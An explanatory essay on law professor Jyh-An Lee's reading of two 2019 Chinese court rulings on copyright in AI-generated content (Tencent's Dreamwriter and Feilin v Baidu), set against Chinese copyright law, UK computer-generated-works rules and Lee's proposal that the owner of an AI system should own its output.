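# Jyh-An Lee on Chinese court rulings about AI-generated content

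## Jyh-An Lee and the Chinese law behind the rulings

Jyh-An Lee is a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) who writes on intellectual property and the internet, often in China. In February 2022, Lee and Rita Matulionyte, a senior lecturer at Macquarie Law School in Sydney, published an article on who should own AI-generated content, meaning text, images or other material whose expression comes from an AI system, however much a human directs it. The article analyses two Chinese judgments from 2019. In *Tencent v Yingxun*, a district court in Shenzhen found copyright in a stock-market report by Tencent's Dreamwriter software. In *Feilin v Baidu*, the Beijing Internet Court considered an article on entertainment-industry litigation that drew on a commercial legal database. Lee and Matulionyte's comments on these cases are hard to follow without some knowledge of Chinese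 copyright law, which the legislature has amended since the judgments.

According to ADNDRC's *Jyh-An Lee*, a curriculum vitae from the Asian Domain Name Dispute Resolution Centre, Lee earned law and business degrees from National Taiwan University in 1998 and 2001, a master's in law from Harvard in 2004, and a doctorate from Stanford in 2009. Lawrence Lessig, the copyright scholar who co-founded Creative Commons, chaired the doctoral committee, and Lee later led the legal side of Creative Commons in Taiwan. CUHK Law's *Prof. Jyh-An Lee*, the faculty's profile page, also lists work as a practising lawyer in Taiwan, a seat on the Taiwanese committee advising on copyright amendment, and a Stanford fellowship in law and economics. The fellowship may help explain the 2022 article, which argues for an ownership rule on grounds of legal certainty and transaction costs, and hardly at all on what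 authors deserve. Lee joined CUHK in 2014 and became a full professor there in 2021.

### Lee's publications on the subject

Lee gave talks on machine-made works before either Chinese ruling, including one in August 2018 titled "Machine Creativity". Lee later edited *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Oxford University Press, 2021) with Reto Hilty of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition and Kung-Chung Liu of Singapore Management University. According to CUHK Law's *Prof. Jyh-An LEE's co-edited book, Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the book grew out of a conference on 28 and 29 November 2019, less than four weeks before the Shenzhen court decided the Dreamwriter case.

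Lee's chapter, "Computer-Generated Works under the CDPA 1988", is about the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. The Act protects works that a computer generates with no human author, and it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author. Mezei (2022), in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, writes that the chapter examines originality and authorship under the Act and raises the unsettled question of what justifies such copyright. Hong Kong, where Lee teaches, is one of the few places with a similar provision. Mainland China has none, so judges there had to solve the problem from general principles.

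Two journal articles complete the list. *The Pathway Towards Digital Superpower* (Lee and Li, 2021) discusses copyright reform in mainland China; Yangzi Li was then a doctoral student at CUHK. *Copyright in AI-generated works* (Matulionyte and Lee, 2022), published in *SCRIPTed*, contains the commentary on the two rulings. Its subtitle refers to lessons from patent law, and its argument is not mainly about China; the Chinese cases fill only six or seven of its thirty-one pages. It uses them as examples of two possible answers, that copyright should go to the developer (the person or company that builds an AI system) or to the user (the person or company that operates it to produce a particular output). It then makes its own proposal, that the owner of the AI system should own the output by default.

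### What counts as a work

Chinese copyright protects only a "work". The People's Republic adopted its Copyright Law in 1990 and has amended it three times, most recently on 11 November 2020. That amendment took effect on 1 June 2021, so both judgments that Matulionyte and Lee discuss applied the older text.

Article 3 of the current law, in the National People's Congress's English version (2020), defines works as "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science that are original and can be expressed in a certain form. It then lists nine categories, including written works and computer software. In *The Status of the Object of Copyright*, Feng and Cong (2024) divide the definition into four conditions: the right field, originality, some external form, and intellectual achievement. Machine-written text easily meets the conditions of field and form, since a market report, for example,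 is plainly a piece of writing that anyone can read. The difficulty is in meeting the conditions of originality and intellectual achievement.

Before the amendment, Article 3 only listed kinds of work. The definition was in the Implementing Regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issues and which rank below a statute. The 2002 text, available from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers original intellectual creations that people can reproduce "in a tangible form". The legislature moved the definition into the statute and relaxed the wording on form. Feng and Cong trace the new wording to committee members who pointed out that an oral work, such as a speech, needs no tangible copy to deserve protection.

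The last category on the list also changed. It used to cover only other works provided for in laws and administrative regulations, but now covers any other intellectual achievement with the characteristics of a work. Courts can therefore apply the definition to an unfamiliar kind of creation without waiting for the legislature to name it.

All this has limited effect on AI-generated content, because articles and pictures already fit the named categories and both difficult conditions were in the old definition. The choice between "creations" and "achievements" in English versions has no legal significance, since both translate the same new sentence. The translation of the amending decision of the National People's Congress (2020) has "intellectual creations", and the official English text has "intellectual achievements". A 2014 draft might have made a real difference because it defined works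 as "intellectual expressions", which would arguably have drawn attention to the finished text. The word "achievement" gives a judge reason to ask how the text came about, which is an awkward question when software wrote it in two minutes.

Two rules matter for the kind of text in the 2019 cases. Article 5 excludes mere information about facts or happenings from copyright, such as a share price or a count of lawsuits. But Article 15 protects a compilation of unprotected data if its selection or arrangement is original. A report full of figures can therefore be a work because of how its maker chose and ordered them, although anyone may reuse the figures themselves.

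### Originality

The statute requires originality for protection but doesn't define it. In practice, a work is original if its author made it independently and it shows some personal choice or judgment. Feng and Cong compare Chinese law with civil-law countries, which look for the author's personal stamp and a degree of creativity, and common-law countries, which traditionally rewarded effort and investment, the "sweat of the brow". The difference between the two traditions has narrowed since 1991, when the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v Rural* that a work needs independent creation and at least minimal creativity. Feng and Cong write that Chinese courts still have to work out what originality means, and they recommend that the next revision of the law include the courts' answers.

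Judges therefore have a good deal of discretion. No statutory text specifies how much choice is enough or when the choice must be made. The timing hardly mattered while authors wrote their own sentences, but it matters a great deal with software. A developer may choose templates and data sources months before a program produces an article, while a user may choose only a keyword, seconds before. Because originality is undefined, a court can find it in the developer's choices, in the user's, or in neither.

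### Creation, authors and companies

The Implementing Regulations define "creation" more precisely. Article 3 of the Regulations limits it to intellectual activity that directly produces a literary, artistic or scientific work. Organising another person's creation, giving advice, supplying materials or providing other support does not count.

The word "directly" is hard to apply to AI-generated content. The claim that the developer of a writing program also directly made each article needs an argument. A user who types one word into a database looks more like someone placing an order. But the exclusion of support work assumes that the work supports "another person's creation". A patron or research assistant doesn't qualify as the author because somebody else does. If everyone involved with an AI system counts as support, no author remains, and the Regulations do not provide for that case.

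Under Article 11 of the Copyright Law, copyright belongs to the author unless the law provides otherwise, and the author is the natural person who creates the work. Before the 2020 amendment, the article used "citizen" instead of "natural person", and neither term includes machines.

The article makes an exception for organisations. The law deems a company the author of a "legal-entity work" if the company presides over the making of the work, the work represents the company's will, and the company takes responsibility for it. In an ordinary work for hire under Article 18, an employee makes the work while carrying out a task for an employer. The employee is the author and normally keeps the copyright, but the employer has priority in using the work within its business and, for two years, can stop the employee from licensing the same use to anyone else. For some categories, including software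 and drawings that staff make mainly with the employer's resources, the employer holds every right except the right to be named as author. With a legal-entity work, the company holds that right too.

The legal-entity rule is convenient for a business that runs its own AI system, because a court can name the company as author without deciding which engineer or editor made the choices that count. But the rule applies where "a work is created", so there must still be a work first, and its originality must have a source.

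### Protection and ownership

Suppose a program writes an article and a rival website copies it. A court may have to decide whether the article is a work, which is the question of protection. If it is not, there is no copyright to own or to stop the rival. If it is, the court may also have to decide who owns the copyright, which is the question of ownership.

The 2022 article by Matulionyte and Lee deals only with initial ownership, and a footnote sets authorship aside. They note that some scholars see no need for copyright in works that AI produces autonomously, while others expect it to encourage better AI and so bring more creations to the public. They then assume that protection is desirable and argue about who should have it. That is a large assumption, and Lee's co-editor Hilty has disputed it. Mezei reports that Hilty and two colleagues concluded in the 2021 volume that most applications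 of AI lack a theoretical justification for new exclusive rights.

The assumption also fits British law better than Chinese law. The UK statute can protect a work with no human author and uses a separate rule to assign ownership, so whether a work is protected and who owns it are separate questions. Chinese law has no such fallback. The human choices that make a text original also identify its author, who is normally the owner. If a judge finds no such choices, the text does not qualify as a work and the question of ownership never arises. A policy article can reasonably take protection as given, but a Chinese court has to establish it first. When a Chinese court appears to choose between developer and user, it may only be identifying whose choices made the text original.

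### What a Chinese judgment is worth

Existing Chinese law does not specify whether AI-generated content is a work, according to Conventus Law, a legal news service. In July 2026 the National Copyright Administration published a draft revision of the Implementing Regulations, which expands them from 38 articles to 49 but does not mention AI. The regulations had last changed in 2013, according to the National Law Review's *China's National Copyright Administration Releases Draft Amendments to Copyright Law Implementing Regulations* (2026). In *Putting the 2020 Copyright Law into Practice*, Xu (2026) reads the omission of AI as deliberate, since dozens of AI disputes had already reached the courts and the Supreme People's Court had begun drafting an opinion on how to decide them. In September the copyright regulator made rules on training data and generative AI a priority of its five-year plan,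 as MLex reported in *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026). Until such rules arrive, the law on AI output comes mostly from rulings in individual cases.

Both 2019 judgments came from courts of first instance and bind only the parties to each dispute. China is a civil-law country in which judges decide cases from statutes, so a judge in Beijing does not have to follow a Shenzhen district court's view of originality.

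The Supreme People's Court has built a system of selected cases to make decisions more uniform. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor ranks guiding cases at the top of this system in *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*. The court's adjudication committee approves each guiding case, and lower courts should refer to its main points in cases with similar facts and legal issues. Guo Feng, a former judge of the court, calls guiding cases "de facto binding", though scholars dispute whether they are binding in practice.

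Reference cases come next. They appear in the People's Court Case Database, which opened in early 2024 and held 5,216 of them by 23 December 2025. China IP Law Update reports in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024) that judges must search the database and rule in line with similar cases there. But they may not use a reference case as the basis of a judgment, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (2024). The two rules are compatible if a judgment must always rest on the statute and the earlier case only shows how to apply it.

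"Typical cases" are older and less formal. The Supreme People's Court has published them in its gazette since 1985, in edited form, to guide lower courts, educate the public and signal policy. They have no official definition, and *What Do SPC's Typical Cases Do?* (China Justice Observer, 2021) notes that the law empowers the court to issue guiding cases and formal interpretations of statutes but does not mention typical cases. They have still become more important. Zhang Jun, the court's president, favours them because interpretations and other normative documents take a long time to draft, whereas a well-chosen case can address a new problem quickly. This makes them well suited to AI disputes. Lower courts can ignore typical cases without breaking any rule, but Chinese lawyers and in-house counsel read them closely.

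Local courts also publish their own typical cases. *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (National Law Review, 2025) notes that these may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also designated them as typical. On 10 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court released eight typical cases about AI, the first of which was *Li v Liu*, its 2023 ruling on an AI-generated image. The Supreme People's Court had designated two of the eight, and both concern a person's rights over their own voice or likeness, not copyright.

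## The Dreamwriter ruling and Lee's reading of it

### The article and the lawsuit

On 20 August 2018 Tencent published a midday review of the Shanghai stock market on its finance website. The headline put the index up 0.11% at 2671.93 points and listed telecommunications and oil exploration among the leading sectors. Tencent's Dreamwriter software wrote the text within two minutes of the morning close, and a line at the end credited the "Tencent Robot Dreamwriter" with writing it automatically. The article was routine for Dreamwriter, which produced about 300,000 a year, according to Managing IP's *China*.

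The same day, Shanghai Yingxun Technology put the article on its own website, House of Online Loan, without permission. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court Backs Copyrights for AI-Created Works* (2020) recounts that the company copied everything, including the headline and the closing line about the robot. Tencent's Shenzhen company sued in May 2019 in Shenzhen's Nanshan District People's Court. Yingxun argued that copyright could not protect the article because no human creativity had gone into it, an argument the closing line helped support.

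The court held that Yingxun had infringed Tencent's right to make the article available online. Yingxun had already taken the article down, and the court ordered it to pay 1,500 yuan in total ($216, according to China Daily) for Tencent's losses and legal costs. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AI-generated Content*, report that the court dismissed Tencent's requests for a formal apology and an order to stop the infringement, and that neither side appealed. No higher court has therefore reviewed the reasoning.

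The ruling almost certainly dates from 24 December 2019. Matulionyte and Lee give that date when they cite the judgment, as does the case summary that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) prepared for a 2023 forum of judges. China Justice Observer gives 25 November, and a WIPO database entry, *Tencent Company v Yingxun Company*, gives 21 December.

### How the court found a human creation

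The dispute was about the article's originality, not its form, since the article was plainly a piece of writing that anyone could reproduce. According to Zhang and Li, the court tested originality first in the finished text and then in the process that produced it.

In assessing the text, the court asked whether the article was created independently and whether it differed from existing works or showed at least minimal creativity. It found that the article selected and analyzed that morning's market information and had a reasonable structure and clear logic. A reader who knew nothing of Dreamwriter would probably agree. But if this test were enough, any competent machine-written report would pass it, whether or not a person was involved in creating it.

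The second test was whether the process reflected the creator's personal choices, judgment and skill. The court conceded that nobody took part during the two minutes Dreamwriter spent writing the article. If creation meant only those two minutes, the article would just be the result of software running established rules, algorithms and templates. The court refused to define creation so narrowly. Dreamwriter was not self-aware and did not run without a cause, so the court looked at the people whose decisions explained how it ran.

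Dreamwriter worked in four stages. It collected and analysed data, wrote an article once certain trigger conditions were met, checked the text, and sent it out to Tencent's platforms. People had prepared the first three stages. They had chosen the types of data and their format, set the trigger conditions, picked the templates for the article's structure, compiled the corpus of language for the software to use, and trained the model that checked the text.

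The court still had to decide whether this preparation counted as "creation", which the Implementing Regulations limit to intellectual activity that directly produces a work. According to Zhang and Li, the court found that the preparation was an intellectual activity and that it had a direct connection to the article's expression. The second finding is slightly weaker than what the regulation requires, because preparation can be directly connected to a text without directly producing it, and much of the ruling depends on this difference.

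Dreamwriter's team made its choices about material, theme and style before the software wrote the article, whereas an ordinary author makes them while writing. According to WIPO's summary, the court regarded this delay as inherent in software-generated writing and saw no reason why it should affect originality. The court also observed that the article could have been expressed differently. A team with different templates would have got a different article from the same figures.

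This is persuasive for a single article but stranger when applied to many. A team can choose a template and a corpus once, and the software can then use them every trading day. Under the court's reasoning, those same few choices make each report original, perhaps including reports that nobody at Tencent read before publication.

### The developer as owner

As Matulionyte and Lee read the case, Tencent convinced the court that the software developer had contributed originality to the article and should therefore own it. The court reached this conclusion by applying the ordinary doctrine of originality.

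Lee compares the court's method to how courts usually treat compilations, whose originality lies in selection and arrangement. In Dreamwriter's case, the developer chose the criteria for selecting and arranging market data, and the software then applied them.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because the compiler of an anthology picks the poems themselves, while Dreamwriter's team picked rules for choosing figures that did not exist yet. The court also classified the article as a written work, not as a compilation. That could matter in a dispute over a partial copy, but Yingxun had copied the whole article, so the court did not need to decide how far the protection extended.

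Matulionyte and Lee call the result exceptional by international comparison. In the United States and most European countries, they write, AI-generated works are not copyrightable because no human creativity goes into them, and courts rarely find that AI developers exercised skill and judgment in the output. Dai and Jin (2023), in *The copyright protection of AI-generated works under Chinese law*, also treat China as the first country to protect such material. They attribute this partly to a broad view of human participation, under which preparation before the software runs is enough. By contrast, in a 2010 Australian case that they cite, the Federal Court refused copyright in telephone directories because the people involved had controlled an automated process without shaping the directories' final form. Yingxun could have made much the same argument about Tencent's team.

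Other cases in Dai and Jin's article make the result look less unusual. In 1985 an English judge held that a computer was only a tool when it produced grids of five-letter sequences by following a man's programmed instructions. Writing those instructions is fairly similar to setting templates for a stock report. In 2020 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected footage that a camera on a hot-air balloon had recorded automatically, because people had chosen the camera's position and settings beforehand. The Beijing High Court upheld the decision in 2021. So "exceptional" is a fair description if Dreamwriter was generating articles by itself, but much less so if it was a complicated tool.

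### Developer, user or company

The bigger problem is the word "developer", because the plaintiff didn't build Dreamwriter. According to WIPO's summary, Tencent Technology (Beijing) built it in 2015, and the plaintiff, Shenzhen Tencent Computer System, was a licensee in the same group. The Beijing company obtained a registration certificate for the software on 9 May 2019. On 13 May it gave the Shenzhen company the exclusive right to use Dreamwriter in China, backdated to August 2015, and agreed that the Shenzhen company would own the copyright in everything Dreamwriter created during the licence. The Shenzhen company sued on 24 May. Tencent's lawyers seem to have been putting the paperwork in order before going to court.

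Sources differ in how they describe the people who made the choices that the court relied on. WIPO's summary describes a team of creators in charge of running Dreamwriter, and Zhang and Li identify them as the plaintiff's employees. China Justice Observer calls them the plaintiff's "development team", and Matulionyte and Lee attribute the choices to the developers. The confusion is understandable, because choosing templates and training a checking model is somewhere between building a program and using it. But if the people who did this worked for the Shenzhen company, they were configuring software that another company had built.

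The court's finding on ownership did not depend on the distinction. According to the Chinese text of *腾讯机器人Dreamwriter撰写文章获著作权保护*, a note by the law firm Rouse, the court held that several teams with different tasks had made the article under the plaintiff's direction, and that it reflected the plaintiff's need and intention to publish stock-market reviews. It was therefore a legal-entity work, and the plaintiff counted as its author. The note's English version mistakenly applies this to the software instead of the article, so an English reader could easily think that Tencent won because it had built the program. DLA Piper (2024) also describes Tencent as the developer, but says it owned the work because it had organised and supervised the creative team.

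The court rewarded a company for directing the production of an article. In Matulionyte and Lee's terms, that company was closer to a user than a developer, although it had far more influence on the text than someone who types a keyword into a database. Their article later comes closer to this description when it gives Tencent as an example of a company that both develops an AI system and uses it to generate works. That is accurate if the Tencent group is treated as a single company, but then the case is poor evidence for preferring developers to users, because the same group was both. Managing IP similarly observes that ownership was easy to decide here and that the judgment leaves open what happens when one business designs the system and another uses it. The court also did not have to choose between the two Tencent companies, because their licence had already settled the matter.

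Ju Yoen Lee (2021), a different Lee, avoids the developer label in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*. In this reading, the Dreamwriter court protected an AI-assisted work, not an AI-generated one, and recognised it as the work of a legal entity. Much of the record supports this. Dai and Jin note that Tencent presented the article as something its staff had made with Dreamwriter's assistance, and that the court treated the software as a tool. They also quote Zhou Bo, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, who regarded the text as the result of human intellectual activity with help from AI. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that the court rejected the idea that Dreamwriter created the article.

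Dai and Jin are less comfortable with the word "assisted". They argue that Chinese courts and scholars have not properly separated computer-assisted from AI-generated material, and that once a judge has called the software a tool, protection follows almost automatically. Tencent's own statements give this argument some support, since it told its readers that a robot had written the article automatically but told the court that its staff had written it with a tool. Practising lawyers writing in Managing IP therefore recommended that companies label such texts as made with the assistance of AI, if they have to label them at all.

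Ju Yoen Lee's account is better on ownership because it matches what the court held. On originality, "assisted" is a bit generous because it suggests a person working on a particular text with some help, and nobody worked on this text during the two minutes the software took to write it. Matulionyte and Lee describe that part of the case well when they say the originality came from earlier choices about how the software would select and arrange its material.

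### Nova v Mazooma

Matulionyte and Lee pair Dreamwriter with *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, an English High Court case decided in January 2006. Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. As someone played, the program assembled a series of images on the screen from stored picture files, and Mr Justice Kitchin had to decide who authored those images.

Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the British rule on computer-generated works, treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. Kitchin J held that this was the programmer, a Mr Jones, who had devised the appearance of the game's elements and the rules for generating each frame, and had written the program. The player affected what appeared on the screen by turning a knob to aim the cue and timing a button press to set the power of the shot. But Kitchin J found that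 all the player had done was "to play the game", without contributing any artistic skill or labour or making any of the necessary arrangements.

Matulionyte and Lee write that in both cases the court favoured the developer because the developer had substantially determined how the output was arranged. But the Nanshan court first had to find human creativity in the output and Kitchin J did not, so the English rule is much easier for a developer to satisfy.

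They then give three reasons why the preference for the programmer in *Nova* does not apply to AI. An AI system needs large amounts of training data, so the people who supply the data and train the system may matter as much as the programmers. Developers also have less control over an AI system because it works from patterns in data, whereas a traditional program follows step-by-step instructions. Finally, many AI users want to use the output commercially, unlike someone playing pool in an arcade, so they have a stronger interest in it than the developer.

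The first two reasons fit the wording of section 9(3) because they bear on who made the arrangements. The third concerns who would benefit from the copyright, which is not part of the section's test, so it is more a reason to change the rule than a way to apply it. Still, British lawyers seem to have moved towards treating users as authors without any change in the wording. In *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, the law firm RPC expects the author of a generative AI output to be, in most cases, the person who enters the prompts.

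Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament acts, but it may not last. When Matulionyte and Lee wrote, British courts had applied it only once, in *Nova*, which did not involve AI. In March 2026 the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed to remove protection for wholly computer-generated works unless evidence of its value appears, and to keep it for works that people make with AI assistance. The government has promised to keep monitoring how people use the provision. By 13 October it had not set out what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright, and a committee chair raised the matter that day in a letter to the minister for creative industries (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

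### Black boxes and templates

Matulionyte and Lee do not think the Dreamwriter reasoning works for all AI. Many models are black boxes, and their developers cannot fully understand how the models reach a result or predict what they will produce. Other people may also operate the system, train it or supply its data, and the developer cannot plan what those people do. If developers cannot foresee the output, it is hard to argue that every part of it reflects their skill or judgment. Matulionyte and Lee conclude that such developers play a much more marginal role than those in *Nova* and Dreamwriter. They do not claim that Dreamwriter itself was a black box.

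On the court's description, the team could mostly predict how the article would be written. It could not know in August 2018 that the index would stand at 2671.93, but it could know roughly what kind of sentence would report the number and where in the article it would go. The uncertainty came from the market, and copyright does not protect facts such as these figures anyway. Similarly, an exchange that supplies prices greatly affects what a stock report contains but hardly affects how it is written.

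Matulionyte and Lee write that Dreamwriter did use machine learning to analyse data, and the team had trained the model that checked the text. The objection is stronger for these uses, and it shows a weakness in the judgment. The court counted training the checking model among the team's creative choices, but teaching software to catch errors has less to do with an article's expression than choosing its template does. The court could have reached the same result without counting that training.

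By contrast, the developer of a large language model does not pick a template for each article and often does not know what users will ask for. It chooses the training data and methods, but this gives it only a weak claim to have shaped any one text. Matulionyte and Lee were right to doubt that a ruling about templates would help such a developer much.

Chinese law may not require foresight at all. The Beijing courts protected the footage from the hot-air balloon, even though whoever positioned the camera could not have known exactly what it would record. Dai and Jin contrast the Chinese approach with that of the US Copyright Office, which refused to protect images in the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* because the user could not predict what Midjourney, an image generator, would produce. The Office looked for control over the result, whereas the Nanshan court accepted human influence on it as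 enough, so the black-box objection is much stronger under the American test. A Chinese judge could accept that nobody foresaw an output and still find enough personal choice in how someone set up the system, whether that person had built it or only used it.

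## Feilin v Baidu and Lee's proposal on who should own AI output

### The law firm's report

Eight months before the Dreamwriter ruling, the Beijing Internet Court heard a similar claim from a plaintiff that had not built or configured the software it used. On 9 September 2018, the Beijing Feilin Law Firm published a report on film-industry litigation on its WeChat account. The next day, a copy appeared on Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by a Baidu company. According to China Daily's *Copyright concerning computer-generated content put to test* (2019), the copy lacked the firm's byline, the introduction, the endnotes and a graph of annual case numbers. The firm sued for infringement of its rights of authorship, distribution and protection against distortion.

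Baidu argued that a Wolters Kluwer legal database had generated the text and graphs automatically, and that the firm had done no research of its own. The database could turn a search into a report, which Matulionyte and Lee describe as containing statistics and charts on matters such as the types of claim, the sums involved, how long courts took to decide and which statutes they cited most.

The court refused to protect the graphs because their shapes varied only with the data, not through anyone's creative choices. It also refused to protect the database's automatic analysis, for a different reason. The firm won on the original material it had added itself. *Beijing Internet Court denies copyright to works created solely by artificial intelligence* (2019), a note in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*, dates the judgment to 25 April 2019, while Matulionyte and Lee give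 26 April.

### An original text without an author

The court accepted that the automatic analysis showed some originality in how it selected and treated the data. But Chinese law also required a natural person to have created it, and the court found that neither the programmers nor the law firm had done so. The programmers had not run the search, so the analysis did not express anything of theirs. The law firm had run it, but typing keywords is not original expression. In the court's view, the database had produced the analysis from the keywords, using its own algorithms, rules and models.

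The reasoning about the programmers is open to question. Someone at Wolters Kluwer must have decided which statistics the report would contain and what kind of chart would show them, and the Dreamwriter court later found originality in similar choices. But finding an author at Wolters Kluwer would not have helped the law firm, so the Beijing court had little reason to look for one.

Ju Yoen Lee reads both this ruling and the Dreamwriter one as protecting a legal entity's AI-assisted writing. This describes what the two plaintiffs won, and it fits Yan's (2021) slides for a judges' course, *Copyrightability of AI-generated Content*, which list the firm's claim to have organised the writing. But the Shenzhen court, unlike the Beijing court, also protected text that software had written by itself.

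### Some rights for the user

Although the court found that the analysis had no author, it preferred private rights to leaving the text free for anyone to copy, because it thought such texts had commercial value and were worth spreading. It chose to give those rights to the user rather than the developer. The developer had already earned its return through licence fees or its intellectual property in the software. The user had started the search and had a plan for the result, and so had more reason to use and share it.

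The court did not call these rights copyright and was vague about what they included. The firm could not sign the analysis as its author but could use "rational means" to show that it had rights in it. In *Legal experts grapple with copyright*, a *South China Morning Post* article, Tracy Qu (2019) quotes the lawyer Xu Xinming's complaint that the court gave no legal basis for its view. The complaint is fair, although Xu also says the court gave the user authorship, which it specifically withheld.

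Matulionyte and Lee also criticise these remarks, which they say went beyond existing copyright law, were not the main conclusion of the judgment, and were at most the judge's personal view of what the law should be. They agree that this user had a stronger interest in the output than the developer, but point out that many users do not, such as the pool player in *Nova*. They also think that neither the firm's contribution nor its investment in the software justified an exclusive right, since it typed one keyword, "film", and the database did the rest. They write that a licence from a more legitimate owner could have served the same function.

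That last point is doubtful. To sue Baidu for copying the analysis, the firm would usually have needed an exclusive licence, not just an ordinary licence to publish it. Wolters Kluwer is unlikely to have granted an exclusive licence over a report that any other subscriber could generate by typing the same word. But the ease of generating identical reports is also a reason not to give the rights to users. If two subscribers search for "film" on the same day and receive the same report, it is unclear which of them should own it.

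### The AI-owner rule

Since neither the developer nor the user seems to be the right owner in every case, Matulionyte and Lee look for another. They rule out the AI itself, because no court has accepted that option and an AI system is not a legal person. In the *South China Morning Post* article of 20 December 2019, four days before the Dreamwriter ruling, Lee told Qu that it would be "quite problematic" to let AI own its work, because the law would have to make the AI an independent legal person, with responsibilities as well as rights. Courts can hold companies, which are also legal persons, to their responsibilities because companies have assets and people who run them. An AI system would have neither unless the law provided them.

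Matulionyte and Lee propose instead that the owner of an AI system should own the copyright in its output, unless a contract provides otherwise. They adapt this AI-owner rule from an English patent case about DABUS, an AI system that Stephen Thaler built and owns. In the High Court's 2020 judgment, Mr Justice Marcus Smith mentioned a general rule that whoever owns a thing, such as a fruit tree, also owns what it produces.

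Matulionyte and Lee find it reasonable that someone could buy an AI system, contribute nothing to its output and still own everything it produced. To those who object, they reply that someone who buys a garden with apple trees owns the apples, even if somebody else planted the trees. In their view, ownership depends on investment rather than contribution, which is also why employers own what their staff invent.

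Matulionyte and Lee find support in the British rule on computer-generated works. Copyright protects authorial works, such as novels, because of their authors' originality, but it protects entrepreneurial works, such as sound recordings, to encourage investment in making them available to the public. They cite Lee's 2021 chapter on the UK Act for this distinction, and other scholars for the view that computer-generated works are closer to the entrepreneurial kind. On that view, the copyright should go to whoever invests in producing the work.

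Lee also told Qu that huge investment had gone into AI without intellectual property protection, which suggested that such protection was not necessary as an incentive. This remark is in tension with the investment rationale but doesn't contradict it, because the 2022 article only assumes that copyright in AI output is desirable. Still, if investors don't need the copyright as an incentive, the case for giving it to them has to rest on fairness or convenience.

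### Four claimed advantages

Matulionyte and Lee mostly argue from convenience. They expect the rule to give more certainty, because a court would only have to find out who owned the system, rather than compare the contributions of the developer, the user, the data suppliers and the trainers. This is easy if one company built the system and kept it, but harder if one company owns the code and another has adapted the model. In a footnote, they accept that people may dispute who owns a system, for instance if its developer had no proper licence for the training data, but leave that problem aside.

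They also claim that the rule would not leave AI output without an owner. A test based on contribution can do so, as the *Feilin* court found when it looked for an author. An AI system nearly always has an owner, so its output would have one too. This is an advantage only to someone who already wants the output to have copyright.

Co-ownership would also be rarer. Suppose a musician makes a song with Magenta, Google's music system, and both the musician and Google have contributed enough to be owners. Each might need the other's permission to license the song. Under the AI-owner rule, the song would belong to Google alone. Matulionyte and Lee admit that co-ownership could still arise if one company's software wrote a text and another company's edited it. They don't say how often that will happen, but many people now use several AI tools on the same work, so such cases may be common.

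The claim that owners would be more willing to give others access comes from Ryan Abbott, a law professor who helps to coordinate Thaler's cases. IBM built its Watson system to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later let other companies use it for work such as financial planning and cancer treatment plans. Abbott argues that IBM would have had less reason to do so if users owned whatever Watson invented. That may be true, but IBM could also have charged for access. The Beijing court made a similar point when it said the database developer had already earned its return.

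### One system and three companies

Suppose a company builds a news-writing system and sells it outright to a second company, which licenses it to a publisher. The publisher uses it to produce articles every day. Assume the articles qualify for copyright and no contract specifies who owns them. The table shows who would own the articles under each rule, and what would change if the builder kept the system and licensed it to the publisher directly.

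| Default rule | Builder sells to a second company, which licenses to the publisher | Builder keeps the system and licenses it to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builder | Builder |
| User | Publisher | Publisher |
| AI owner | Second company | Builder |
| Own and control | Nobody | Nobody |

Matulionyte and Lee consider and reject a variant, the own-and-control rule, which requires the system's owner also to control it when it produces the output. Here the publisher controls a system it doesn't own, so no company meets both conditions and the articles fall into the public domain. If one company builds, owns and runs the system, all four rules give the same result.

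Direct licensing is probably the more common arrangement. Matulionyte and Lee note that IT companies seldom sell software outright and normally license it. The developer then still owns the AI, so in most cases the AI-owner rule favours the same company as the developer rule they had criticised, though for a different reason. They had objected that developers often cannot foresee the output and may have less interest in it than users do. Both objections apply equally to a developer who owns the AI.

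### Users without bargaining power

Matulionyte and Lee acknowledge that their rule creates a difficulty for publishers. A media company that licenses a writing system expects to own the articles, or at least to have exclusive use of them, and might not use the system otherwise. An individual who makes a song with Magenta is in a weaker position, because the provider sets standard terms and has no reason to negotiate, especially if the service is free. They reply that the rule is only a default, so a user can agree to pay more in return for the output, and that owners who offer poor terms will lose users to competitors.

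This is a good answer for the publisher, which can take legal advice, bargain and threaten to switch providers, but a much weaker one for individuals. Competition improves licence terms only if users compare them, and many people will not wonder who owns a song until it has become valuable, when it is too late to switch.

Some providers offer generous terms without any bargaining. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, claims no rights in what its users generate. But this only partly helps the case for an AI-owner rule. Matulionyte and Lee write that a good default suits most parties and lets the others contract around it cheaply. If most providers are content to let users have the output, a rule that gives it to users would meet that standard better.

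### What the High Court decided about DABUS

Matulionyte and Lee misread the case when they present their rule as one that the High Court had already proposed. Their argument about transaction costs does not depend on a precedent.

Thaler applied in 2018 for patents on a food container and a flashing light. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents as its owner. The UK Intellectual Property Office treated the applications as withdrawn, and Thaler appealed. Smith J rejected his claim in paragraph 49 of the judgment. Matulionyte and Lee, however, write that in this paragraph the judge applied the fruit-tree analogy to AI-generated inventions and concluded that the owner of DABUS should own its output. According to the summary in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), Smith J was prepared to accept the fruit rule in general but held that patent law had no such rule,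 and that Thaler's claim was hopeless. Anyone other than the inventor had to get the right to a patent by transfer from the inventor, and DABUS, as a thing, could not transfer anything.

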